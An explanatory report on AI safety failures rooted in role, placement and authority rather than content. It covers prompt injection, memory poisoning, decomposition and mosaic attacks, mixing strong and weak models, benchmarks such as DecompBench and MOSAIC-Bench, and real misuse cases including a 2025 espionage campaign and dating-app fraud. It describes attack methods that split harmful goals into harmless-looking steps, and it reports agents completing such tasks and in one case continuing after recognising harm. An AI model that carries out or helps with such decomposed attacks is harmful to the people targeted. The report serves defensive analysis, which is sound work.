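# AI safety failures where harm lies in an item's role or placement, not its content

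## Content, role and placement

Some text is harmless to read but dangerous to act on. Filters for AI systems mostly check text for harmful content, so they tend to miss failures that depend on where the text is placed in a system and what effects the system allows it to have.

An AI assistant that handles email should respond differently to the same sentence, "send the report to this address", depending on where it appears. If a user types it, the assistant should send the report. If it appears in a web page the user wanted summarised, the assistant might mention it in the summary but should send nothing. The assistant might also have saved the sentence to its long-term memory in March, when the user said it about one particular report. If that note resurfaces in June beside a different report, the assistant should ask before sending anything.

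*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces another sentence through more placements: "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more". On a web page, it is an unverified claim. In long-term memory, it is a preference. Once it becomes part of a workflow policy, it can steer many later tasks, and as a template for filling in tool commands, it can affect what the system buys.

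These examples are not unusual. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) examined AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks that plant instructions in material an AI system reads while working. For each of the 45 planted tasks, one member of the team tried to invent an ordinary situation in which a real user would want the same thing done, and succeeded every time. A house buyer might move $30,000 in instalments under $10,000 to stay within a daily transfer limit, and a user might give an outsider owner rights over a software project because that person is the new technical lead. The same person invented the situations and judged them plausible, and the exercise covered only the requested actions, so the text around a planted instruction may still look odd.

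Five terms help distinguish these cases. *Content* is what an item says or shows, regardless of who sent it, where it sits or what it is for. *Role* is the function an item has in a system, such as user request, tool output, stored memory or training example. *Placement* is where it sits among other items, such as its position in the model's input or in a sequence of requests. *Authority* is a source's right to direct what the system does, rather than only inform it. *Provenance* is a record of where an item came from and what has influenced it since. Authority and provenance are easily confused, but a system may have conclusive evidence that a sentence came from a supplier's invoice and still have no rule about whether suppliers may change payment details.

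### How text reaches a model

A language model reads one sequence of text, called the *context window*, and writes a continuation. This sequence has to contain everything the model uses from outside its training, such as the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, saved notes, and tool results. A program joins these pieces before each call to the model.

The program separates the pieces with role tags, special markers that label each stretch as system text (instructions from whoever deployed the model), user text, or tool output. Training gives models a tendency to treat these stretches differently, but the tags are part of the same sequence as everything else, and how well models follow them is an empirical question. A tag also identifies only the channel the text came through, not its author. If a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat, the stranger's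 words are tagged as user text.

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing its next action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the program that runs this loop, called a harness. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in it, returns the results and repeats until the work is done. If a user wants a summary of a web page, the model might first reply with a call to the tool that fetches pages. The harness fetches the page, adds its text to the model's context window and calls the model again. The window now holds both the user's text and the page's, and the model's next reply could be a summary or a call to the email tool. The harness will act on either one unless a separate permission check stops it.

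In Joshi's scheme, authority starts with the person at the keyboard, whose typed messages are marked as such. Six kinds of input count only as data until a permission layer gives them authority: the model's own output, tool and web content, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and anything that starts work when nobody is there. The scheme is hard to implement fully, and Joshi's own harness failed an item on a checklist Joshi ran, which requires a fence around outside text.

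### What a filter computes

A *content classifier*, also called a guard model or filter, labels a piece of text, such as a user's message or a model's reply, as safe or unsafe, often with a category of harm. Two widely used examples, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, sort chat inputs and outputs by a fixed list of harms. *Safety Sentry* (2026) describes this as "treating safety as a property of text in isolation".

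A classifier f(x) labels an item x as 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. The actual harm, h(x, c), also depends on the item's context c: who sent it, through which channel, what came before it, what the user has authorised, and what the system will do with it next. Because f does not take c as input, it gives the same answer for "send the report to this address" whether the sentence came from the user or from a web page. Since h differs between those cases, f must be wrong in at least one of them.

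For some content, the context c hardly matters. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, observe that a piece of disinformation does the same damage whoever asked for it. In such cases h(x, c) reduces to a function of x alone, which a classifier can in principle learn. The harm of an action, however, does depend on context. Li and Zhao compare the authority an action a exercises, auth(a), with the authority A that the user granted, and the action overreaches when auth(a) is not contained in A. A command to delete account 7731 is harmless as a string, but it does harm if the user never granted the right to delete accounts, or if the instruction behind it came from a document the agent was reading.

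*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) makes a similar argument about the organisation that deploys an agent. Forwarding an email to an outside address is routine if the company treats that address as a trusted contact and a leak if it does not. In the notation above, h(x, c₁) = 1 and h(x, c₂) = 0 for the same x in two contexts.

An obvious response is to have the filter read the whole transcript, which supplies much of what a single message leaves out. There is some evidence that this kind of information matters. Zhang and Jiang used a general-purpose language model as a judge. With full context, it detected 62.7% of the harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, a benchmark of plainly criminal requests, and 59.3% of AgentDojo's planted tasks, so the first rate was 1.06 times the second. Without context, it was 3.60 times the second. These figures are rough because AgentDojo supplied only 27 tasks. In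 a companion test, adding the user's goal to a rule-based filter as plain text was not enough, and the filter also needed a way to compare the goal with the action.

Even a longer transcript may not be enough to determine the right decision. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, points out that two identical visible transcripts can call for different decisions because different policies govern them. Li and Zhao argue that granted authority is missing from what the model reads, so no amount of training can make the model stay within its limits. That looks too strong as a general claim, because a developer can write the policy into the system text and the user's request is normally in the context window. But the words alone cannot establish whether a statement about authority is genuine, since anyone can write a web page that claims to come from an administrator.

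### Two forms of failure

In one form of this failure, each item x₁, x₂ and so on is harmless alone, but the set is harmful. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe attackers who spread a harmful goal over benign-looking turns of a conversation. The same can happen with the steps of a task. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, breaks harmful tasks into steps. None of the guard models tested on it flagged more than 5% of the first steps. When all the steps were joined into one text, the best model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, flagged 27%. Combining the steps therefore helps, but a person or system still has to recognise the combined harm, which the guard models mostly failed to do.

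In the other form, an item gets authority it should not have, and a single item is enough to cause harm. The best-known case is *prompt injection*, in which text from a source without authority gets a model to act as if an authorised party had instructed it. Siu and colleagues imagine a research assistant summarising a public web page that contains a sentence presented as an administrator's order to delete all stored summaries. The order would be legitimate if it came from the user, but not from the page's writer, and the assistant cannot check whether an administrator wrote it.

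In systems with memory, the authority problem can appear long after an item is stored. Chen and colleagues separate permission to store an item from what they call activation authority, the right of a stored item to influence a later decision. A system can correctly store a web page's claim, then fail months later by retrieving it and treating it as an instruction. Kasneci and Kasneci call such memory "silently authoritative".

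If the harm lies in a combination of items, the judge needs to see more of them, but if it lies in misplaced authority, more items may not help, and the judge needs a trustworthy record of who said what and what they were entitled to ask for. Some attacks involve both kinds of harm. Chen and colleagues cite one that spreads prohibited content over several interactions with an agent's memory, to be combined later.

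Disguised content is a different problem. Dangerous instructions can be written in a cipher, in a rare language or as a picture of text, but once they are decoded, any reader can find the harm in them, whatever c is. If a filter misses them, better decoding would fix the problem. By contrast, "Send the report to this address" has nothing in it to decode. A rough test is to give the fully decoded item to a careful person who doesn't know where it came from. If that person can point to the harm, it was in the content. Attackers can combine the methods, for instance by printing an instruction in white on a white web page so that human visitors overlook it, but hiding the instruction doesn't give it any more authority.

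Jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into something it should refuse, also differs from prompt injection, although people often confuse the two. Siu and colleagues distinguish them by source. A jailbreak comes from an authenticated user who is entitled to give instructions, so checking who is speaking does not reveal the problem, which is the objective.

### Older versions of the problem

Misplaced authority was a problem in computer security well before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had a licence to write files in its system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the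 same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler's licence covered that directory.

The file name was an ordinary string, and the code that wrote to it was correct. Hardy considers three obvious repairs. The compiler could reject names in other directories, but users need those. It could reject names in its own directory, but someone with proper access might want to put output there. It could reject the billing file by name, but that was not the only sensitive file. All three are content filters for file names, and they fail for the same reason f(x) fails. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had "no way to keep them apart". Hardy's remedy is the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would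 have to supply a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use it to write the debugging output and use its own capability to write the statistics.

Siu and colleagues call indirect prompt injection (the kind that arrives in a web page, document or email) the confused deputy "in agent form". The comparison fits well, but an agent is in a worse position than Hardy's compiler because the agent receives instructions and data in one stream of prose, while the compiler received the file name in a slot meant for file names.

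The combination problem has also been studied in database security. Sushil Jajodia, in a chapter of Burns (1993), *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, says the *aggregation problem* occurs when a collection of items deserves a higher classification than any item by itself. The classic example is an organisation whose telephone directory is secret although each listing in it is not. Jajodia distinguishes this from data association, where the link between items is sensitive. For example, lists of employees and of salaries may both be open while the pairing of names with salaries is secret.

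Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *NCSC Technical Report* 005, written for the US National Computer Security Center, stress that such a leak can happen without anyone breaking a security mechanism. In a communications network, for example, knowing that one or two circuits are down is of little use to an attacker, but a full list of outages may reveal that the whole network temporarily depends on a single point. They also report that it is hard to get anyone to say how many entries a list of Army units can contain before it becomes secret, and that some researchers consider such rules fundamentally unsound.

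Jajodia's chapter describes keeping a history of each user's queries and checking every new query against it, a countermeasure with an obvious counterpart in AI systems. Jajodia thought it might be too cumbersome in practice and would catch only limited kinds of inference. A more basic problem is that nobody can determine precisely what a user already knows, and the missing information may come from outside the database.

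The most general of the older ideas comes from privacy theory. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, argues that every situation has norms about what information fits it. Patients don't mind telling doctors about their health, and borrowers don't mind telling banks about their finances. *Contextual integrity* holds while people respect those norms and breaks when, for example, information moves to a setting where it does not belong. Nissenbaum also describes a man whom four strangers notice on the same day. One sees his clothes, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son's schooling, and a fourth sees him at a march for gay and lesbian rights. No single observation need be intrusive, but a database that joins them can be. Nissenbaum singles out two practices, moving information between settings and combining it, which closely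 resemble the two forms of failure above.

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, requires both the gathering and the passing on of information to suit the context. Her later *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* makes the theory more exact by describing a flow of information with five parameters: sender, recipient, subject, type of information and transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). Most of these would belong in c. However, the theory covers who may know something, and an agent also needs to know who may tell it what to do.

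It also does not explain where the norms come from. In 1998 Nissenbaum admitted that she had no ready theory of contexts and their particular norms. Li and Zhao list much the same gap among the open problems for agents, namely how to express what a user has authorised in an open-ended task and how much of that authorisation a system may infer.

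## Harmful goals split into harmless requests

In a *decomposition attack*, someone splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, sends them to an AI system separately and combines the answers. The system never receives the goal, and the person can combine the answers where the system has no access, such as in a spreadsheet on their own computer.

Suppose a newspaper quotes an anonymous hospital employee about a dangerous night on an understaffed ward, and a manager wants to know who talked. The hospital's AI assistant should refuse to identify the source. So over a week the manager asks it instead for the rota for that night, the expense claims for a conference the source mentioned, and a list of staff with the job title given in the article. Out of 900 employees, 60 worked that night, 45 went to the conference and 30 have the title. If the lists are unrelated, the number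 of people expected to be on all three by chance is 900 × (60/900) × (45/900) × (30/900), or 0.1. If only one person is on all three lists, that person is therefore very probably the source.

Managers ask for rotas, expenses and job titles all the time, so a filter that blocked such requests would mostly block ordinary work. Each list alone leaves at least 30 candidates. To recognise the problem, the assistant would have to connect the three requests to one another and to an article that nobody has shown it.

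### Mosaic prompts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) called this kind of attack a *mosaic prompt* in *LLM Censorship*. They credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea. Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics forbid robots to harm people, but several robots could together poison someone by each doing something that seemed innocent.

In their notation, a forbidden text w is a combination S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where each e is a piece that a filter permits and S is the structure that fits the pieces together. One of their examples is a malicious program whose functions are all ordinary when a user requests them one at a time. The user can request each piece in a fresh conversation, so when the filter checks e₂ it has no access to e₁, e₃ or S. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the filter already classifies every piece correctly.

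However, the requester has to know S and which pieces to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that will output any letter of the alphabet. A user could assemble any forbidden text from its outputs, but only by already knowing the text. The attack is useful only if the pieces contain information the requester lacks. In the hospital example, S is trivial (comparing three lists) and all the useful information is in the pieces. For a complicated engineering project, working out how the parts fit together may be most of the work, although a user could sometimes get that from the model too.

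A provider could in principle rule out mosaic prompts by allowing only a fixed set of inputs and outputs and checking every combination of them. But the model would then be little more than a lookup table, and Glukhov and colleagues admit that the checking could require an unreasonable amount of resources. They prefer to treat the issue as a computer security problem, which providers can reduce with access controls and user monitoring but cannot eliminate.

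### A strong model and a weak one

In a mosaic prompt, every piece must be harmless. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, dropped that condition by letting the attacker use more than one model. They argue that many harmful tasks consist of a hard part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. The attacker can have a leading model do the hard part and a weaker model that rarely refuses do the rest.

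The test used 300 programming tasks, each of which called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, refused almost every time and never succeeded. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model with public weights, succeeded on 2.0% of the tasks when it tried them in one go and 3.3% when the tasks were split and it did both halves. When Opus did the harmless half and Llama the harmful one, the rate was 42.7%. In this pairing, nearly all of the gain therefore came from the stronger model's work rather than from splitting alone.

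Other pairings gained less. Mistral 7B already succeeded on 24.3% of the tasks alone and reached 49.7% with Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B went from 25.3% to 31.3%. The relative gain was larger in a similar test with image generators. In one category of scenes, two models each produced the requested explicit images at most 2% of the time alone, but 30% of the time when used together.

Some tasks are hard for a person to divide, so Jones and colleagues also automated the division. The weak model proposed related but harmless problems, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples for the harmful task. With Opus as the strong model, Mixtral's success rate on 130 hacking tasks rose from 10.8% to 21.5%. In this version, the strong model supplies only examples, not parts of the final product, so a search of its output for fragments of the harmful result would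 find none.

These percentages are rough. A language model wrote the programming and hacking tasks, GPT-4 judged the answers because security experts would have cost too much, and all the models are long out of date. Jones and colleagues also concede that a good jailbreak might have worked better on some tasks. But the argument about testing does not depend on the exact figures. A developer that tests only whether its own model produces harmful output can get a perfect score and still release a model that supplies the missing part of someone's harmful project.

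Splitting a harmful goal into harmless requests can work without a second model. Srivastav and Zhang (2025), in *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, used one model throughout and raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of forbidden answers from 9% to 95%. They too tested only small or old models.

### DecompBench

These experiments mostly concerned text, code and images. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark that tests whether splitting also works on agents, which can take actions. Its 253 tasks take place in a simulated workplace with a database, file storage, a chat service and a system for managing code. They cover eight kinds of harm, including data theft, financial crime and harassment of particular people.

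A valid task had to meet four criteria. The whole task had to be harmful. It had to require several steps that depended on one another. Each step had to be harmless on its own, but completing all of them had to achieve the original harm. The whole task also had to be too difficult for a weak model that never refuses, since an attacker who could use that model would have no reason to split the task.

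To build such tasks, the researchers catalogued 335 neutral actions that the workplace's services allow, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 templates for harmful plans, each a graph of dependent steps. Software filled the steps with suitable actions, and GPT-4o turned each completed plan into a single instruction that describes only the final aim. The researchers checked the results by hand.

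GPT-4o also produced the split versions, which have three to nine requests per task and six on average. They keep each operation separate from the details that would reveal the harm, because a neutral action stops being neutral once those details are filled in. For example, a request to insert rows into a database is routine unless it specifies backdated entries for an audit log.

Kothamasu and colleagues gave each task to seven agents in both forms. In the split form, the researchers cleared the conversation history after every request, to imitate an attacker who uses a new account each time. The agent's changes to files and databases remained, so the results of the requests accumulated in the workplace, whereas the hospital manager had to compare the lists. An attack counted as successful only if it passed every check for its task. Most checks automatically inspected the files, databases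 and services afterwards. A split task counted as refused if the agent refused any of its requests.

| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Attack success, whole task | Attack success, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
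| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones, even though each split task gave them about six chances to refuse. Splitting the tasks raised the attack success rates against these six agents from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused relatively few tasks in either form.

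GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused more split tasks than the other agents and completed fewer than the rest of the six. Refusals account for only 32% and 26% of their failures, respectively, so better safety training doesn't explain most of them. Kothamasu and colleagues, who read the transcripts, blame overthinking. Across all seven agents, 68% to 97% of the failures on split tasks were mistakes in carrying out the work, such as malformed commands. These mistakes are a weak safeguard because developers are trying hard to eliminate them.

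Splitting probably also made the work easier, because a short, concrete request leaves less to figure out than a broad instruction. Some of the rise in success may therefore have nothing to do with refusals, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Content classifiers did no better than the agents. Three guard models that played no part in building the benchmark judged all 1,522 split requests one at a time, and each labelled about 97% of them benign, flagging around 46. Even if every flag fell in a different task, stopping a task at its first flag would interrupt only about 46 of the 253 tasks, or 18%. A person who labelled 150 of the requests agreed with the guards 95% to 99% of the time, so the guards do not seem to have missed anything obvious in the individual requests.

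#### The control, and what it leaves open

To check that the tasks were hard enough, the researchers gave the undivided versions to a copy of Llama 3.1 8B modified to remove its refusals. It refused none of the 253 tasks but completed none of them. It passed 5.9% of the individual checks, fewer than any of the seven agents, even though most of those agents refused about nine tasks in ten. Removing refusals was not enough to complete the tasks, which is why an attacker would want to use a more capable model.

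But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and attackers can get better ones. Anyone can download Qwen3-Coder-30B, which completed 15.7% of the whole tasks with its refusals intact. GLM-5.3 also has public weights, and a copy without refusals might complete many of the tasks whole. The control shows that the tasks are too hard for one weak model. Whether attackers need to split them depends on the best model they can get without safeguards, and the available models keep improving.

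A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose harmful goals that divide cleanly, so their results can't show how many harmful goals do. The 97% figure also partly reflects this choice, because GPT-4o was instructed to write requests that look harmless. The researchers also ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 multi-turn tasks that other researchers had adapted from earlier benchmarks. There, splitting cut GPT-5-mini's refusals from 46.0% to 24.4% and raised its attack success from 32.6% to 48.5%. The effect is in the same direction as on DecompBench but much smaller, and it may be the better guide to goals that weren't chosen for being easy to divide.

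Some of the split versions also hide harmful material in a stored file that a later request only refers to. This is closer to disguise than to splitting, and a guard that opened the file might catch it. Nearly half of the tasks involve audit tampering or financial crime, all the tasks are in English, and the four larger agents had only one run each.

Clearing the history puts the agents at a disadvantage, but it is realistic. A monitor that kept a record of a user's recent requests might link them, but as Kothamasu and colleagues point out, an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or send them to different companies' models.

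### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

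The attackers' software kept track of the overall plan. It divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as looking for weaknesses in a network or checking whether a password worked, and passed them to separate instances of Claude. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets. They stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, according to a shorter account that Anthropic published alongside the full report.

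Besides splitting the attack into tasks, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. Real security testers do scan networks and try passwords with the owner's permission, and the cover story implied that the attackers had this permission when they did not. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of cyberattacks, lists the division into tasks alongside the crafted prompts and false personas. Neither organisation estimates how much each tactic contributed.

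Parts of Anthropic's account also don't fit well with the idea that Claude worked only on harmless fragments. Claude sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence services and kept track of operations across multi-day sessions. Without the cover story, some of this work would have looked suspicious even to someone who saw only one task. Although the campaign is good evidence that real attackers split their goals, it is weaker evidence that splitting alone would have been enough.

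Anthropic detected the attackers through their sustained activity. At the operation's peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic then spent ten days working out its extent and banning accounts as it found them. All of this information comes from Anthropic, which could observe only activity on its own service.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now used the method it had described in November 2025.

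The same report describes a case similar to the experiments of Jones and colleagues, but involving fraud instead of code. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used several companies' models for separate jobs. Claude played the romantic partners and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Another company's model suggested replies for the human gig workers who handled video calls, and an image model made the profile pictures. Anthropic concluded that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", since the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. That conclusion may be slightly generous, because the instructions also told the personas never to admit that they were automated, and in a few of the sampled conversations Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on.

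### Distillation

*Distillation* means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

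A typical request asked Claude to analyse data carefully and explain its reasoning, which thousands of legitimate customers might also want. Anthropic objected to the pattern, in which hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of one request tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It traced the campaigns largely through information about the accounts, such as shared payment methods, network addresses and synchronised timing.

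Distillation combines answers differently from a decomposition attack. The hospital manager needs all three lists, but a distiller could lose any thousand of its answers with little effect. There is no S to discover, and no final request completes the harm. The requests do not have to come from the distiller, because some developers buy records of other people's conversations with Claude from the resellers that relayed them.

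By September 2026, Anthropic was describing much larger campaigns. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. When it banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another, so it now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them. However, these requests were less ordinary than the earlier ones, because each included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning. A classifier can look for that instruction, and Anthropic has built classifiers to detect this sort of extraction, so the content of requests is still somewhat useful for detection.

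The US and Chinese governments disagree about whether the distillation is harmful. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, a US intelligence agency, issued an advisory with the FBI and the national cybersecurity agency, CISA. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the agencies accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", and that China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports a fuller reply from China's Ministry of Commerce. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American companies, and that calling it an attack is a double standard.

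The ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic agrees that distillation is widely used and legitimate. Distillation is not illegal, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to train competitors. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter. Its strongest complaint is about fake identities and stolen payment cards, which would be wrong whatever the accounts were for. It also argues that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. That would harm the public, but the harm depends on what the new developer does with the model.

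People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. AsiaOne quotes a US official as saying Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

Scale raises a further difficulty because Anthropic defines illicit distillation as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy a model's abilities without authorisation, but gives no number for "industrial-scale". AsiaOne notes that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used them to build training examples for one of Alibaba's models, and described the work openly in a paper. Any numerical threshold might be hard to defend, and database researchers had the same trouble choosing one for their lists of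 Army units.

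## Harmless steps that combine into a harmful result

The hospital manager could compare the three lists on a private computer that the assistant couldn't access. In other cases, the pieces accumulate in something the defender owns, such as a codebase or a company's files. The defender can then in principle inspect the whole result, but the agent doing the work may never receive a request that looks harmful.

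Li, He and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *STAC*. A user asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive to save space, then to delete the original, since the archive contains everything. Finally, the user asks it to free up disk space by deleting all ZIP files, which destroys the only remaining copy. The last request does this damage only because of the first two, which are both recorded in the agent's context window.

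Li and colleagues built 483 attacks of this kind, each with two to six steps. They wrote the early exchanges themselves and gave them to the agent as a conversation history. An automated attacker then had up to three tries at obtaining the last step, and succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average across eight agents. But on 390 of the attacks, asking for the last step with no history still succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full sequence. The attacker also knew exactly which files and tools the agent had. An attacker without that knowledge succeeded only 35.5% of the time against GPT-4.1, on 32 tasks with real file and browser tools.

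Telling the agent to consider the whole conversation and weigh harms and benefits before every action cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 87.4% to 58.6% on the first try, but by the third try the rate was back up to 86.7%.

### Three routine tickets

Software teams usually divide their work into tickets, short descriptions of a feature to add or a bug to fix. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested whether someone who writes tickets could get a coding agent to create a security flaw without mentioning one. The attacker might be a malicious employee or someone who has taken over a manager's account.

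In one example, the first ticket adds a free-form field to user records, the second lets people update it, and the third fixes a bug that stops the updates from being saved. Afterwards, a logged-in user can store data that labels them an administrator. The label gives them no extra access until another part of the program relies on it.

The benchmark has 199 of these three-ticket chains, for ten web applications in five programming languages. Each chain comes with a program that installs the finished code, attempts the attack and records whether it worked. Steinberg and Gal kept a chain only if their own reference code was secure after each of the first two tickets but exploitable after the third. This test is stronger evidence of a combined harm than a language model's opinion that each step is innocent. They also repeated 100 successful attacks by hand and confirmed all of them.

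Nine coding agents worked through the chains. Each agent started a new session for every ticket and could read the existing code but not the earlier tickets. The finished code was exploitable in 53.3% to 85.9% of cases, depending on the agent. The agents refused only twice across more than 5,000 tickets, both times in the same chain. When an attack failed, it was almost always because the agent had written a safe version by chance or had broken the application.

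Steinberg and Gal also asked four of the agents to make each chain's whole change in a single request. Only 0% to 20.4% of the results were vulnerable. The two Claude models refused most of these requests, while the two GPT models mostly wrote secure code.

This comparison changes more than the number of requests. The direct request was phrased as an ordinary ticket, but it described how the finished code should behave. In the refusals that Steinberg and Gal quote, Claude treated it as an open request for a vulnerability. The three tickets hid that purpose. Some of the difference may therefore come from hiding the purpose rather than from splitting the work. Putting the three original tickets into one request would have separated the two effects.

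#### Does missing context explain the gap?

An agent that sees only the third ticket may not realise what that ticket completes. To test this explanation, Steinberg and Gal ran the chains again with all three tickets in one conversation. By the last ticket, the agent had read everything the attacker had asked for. If missing context were the only cause of the gap between staged and direct requests, the staged success rate should have fallen to about the direct rate.

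| Agent | Staged, separate sessions | Staged, one conversation | Direct request | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 85.9% | 63.3% | 20.4% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 59.8% | 9.3% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8% | 43.2% | 0% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.3% | 42.7% | 1.9% | 21% |

Steinberg and Gal report that the single conversation closed about 50% of the gap for the median agent, but their figures for individual agents imply less. For GPT-5.3, for example, the gap was 85.9 − 20.4 = 65.5 points, and the single conversation closed 22.6 of them, or 35%. The Gemini and Kimi agents, which did not take the direct test, hardly changed. By either measure, much of the gap remained when the agents had all three tickets, so missing context cannot be the sole cause.

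Another likely cause is that nobody asked the agents to look for flaws. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) supports this with experiments that involved no attacker. Agents received identical programming tasks in projects where the neighbouring code was either secure or insecure. When it was insecure, they tended to write similar flaws into the new code. When later asked to review or explain their work, they often recognised the flaws and traced them to the existing code, so they had the relevant knowledge but had not applied it while programming.

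### Reviewing the finished code

A company can also have a second model review the code before accepting it. Steinberg and Gal tested ten reviewer models on the combined change from each chain. When told to act as a senior engineer doing a normal review, the models approved an average of 24.8% of the exploitable changes, ranging from 9.5% to 38.2%. Access to the entire codebase reduced the average to 16.4%.

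Steinberg and Gal got better results by telling five reviewers to act as penetration testers, security specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to try to write a working attack. These reviewers approved between 3.0% and 17.6% of the exploitable changes. Sonnet 4.6 approved the fewest, at about $0.18 per review. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model with public weights, approved 11.6%, at about a tenth of a cent per review. Giving Gemma the whole codebase raised that rate by 11 percentage points, perhaps because the extra code distracted it from the change. Semgrep, a conventional scanner that searches code for known patterns, missed 56.3%.

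To measure false alarms, Steinberg and Gal ran the small model on 608 changes that popular open-source projects had already accepted. It rejected 28 (4.6%), though the rate ranged from zero in two projects to 12% in another. At the average rate, a team that reviews 1,000 changes, one of them malicious, would get about 46 false alarms and have an 88% chance of catching the malicious one. That may be acceptable if a person can check each alarm quickly. Steinberg and Gal treated every accepted change as safe, so a few of the alarms may have been correct. They did not measure false alarms for the larger reviewers, whose low miss rates may partly reflect a tendency to reject changes in general.

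The improvement may also shrink in practice, because Steinberg and Gal developed the chains against neutral reviewers. An attacker who expected a penetration tester to review the tickets could write them differently. Steinberg and Gal also discarded about half of roughly 400 candidate chains, often because the attack did not work reliably. The 53% to 86% range therefore measures how agents handle carefully chosen attacks on web applications, not how often ordinary tickets combine into a vulnerability.

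### Skills that pass inspection one at a time

Agents can also combine components that strangers wrote. A *skill* is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. People share skills on public marketplaces, where security checks usually examine one skill at a time.

*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ordinary skills. One loads settings, including secret keys, from a file, and the other sends whatever data it receives to a web address. An agent that uses them together can send the keys to an outsider.

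Inspecting single components more carefully cannot fully solve this problem. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a minimal case. Suppose a forbidden result requires two capabilities, and two agents each have a different one. The agents can reach the result together, though neither can reach it alone.

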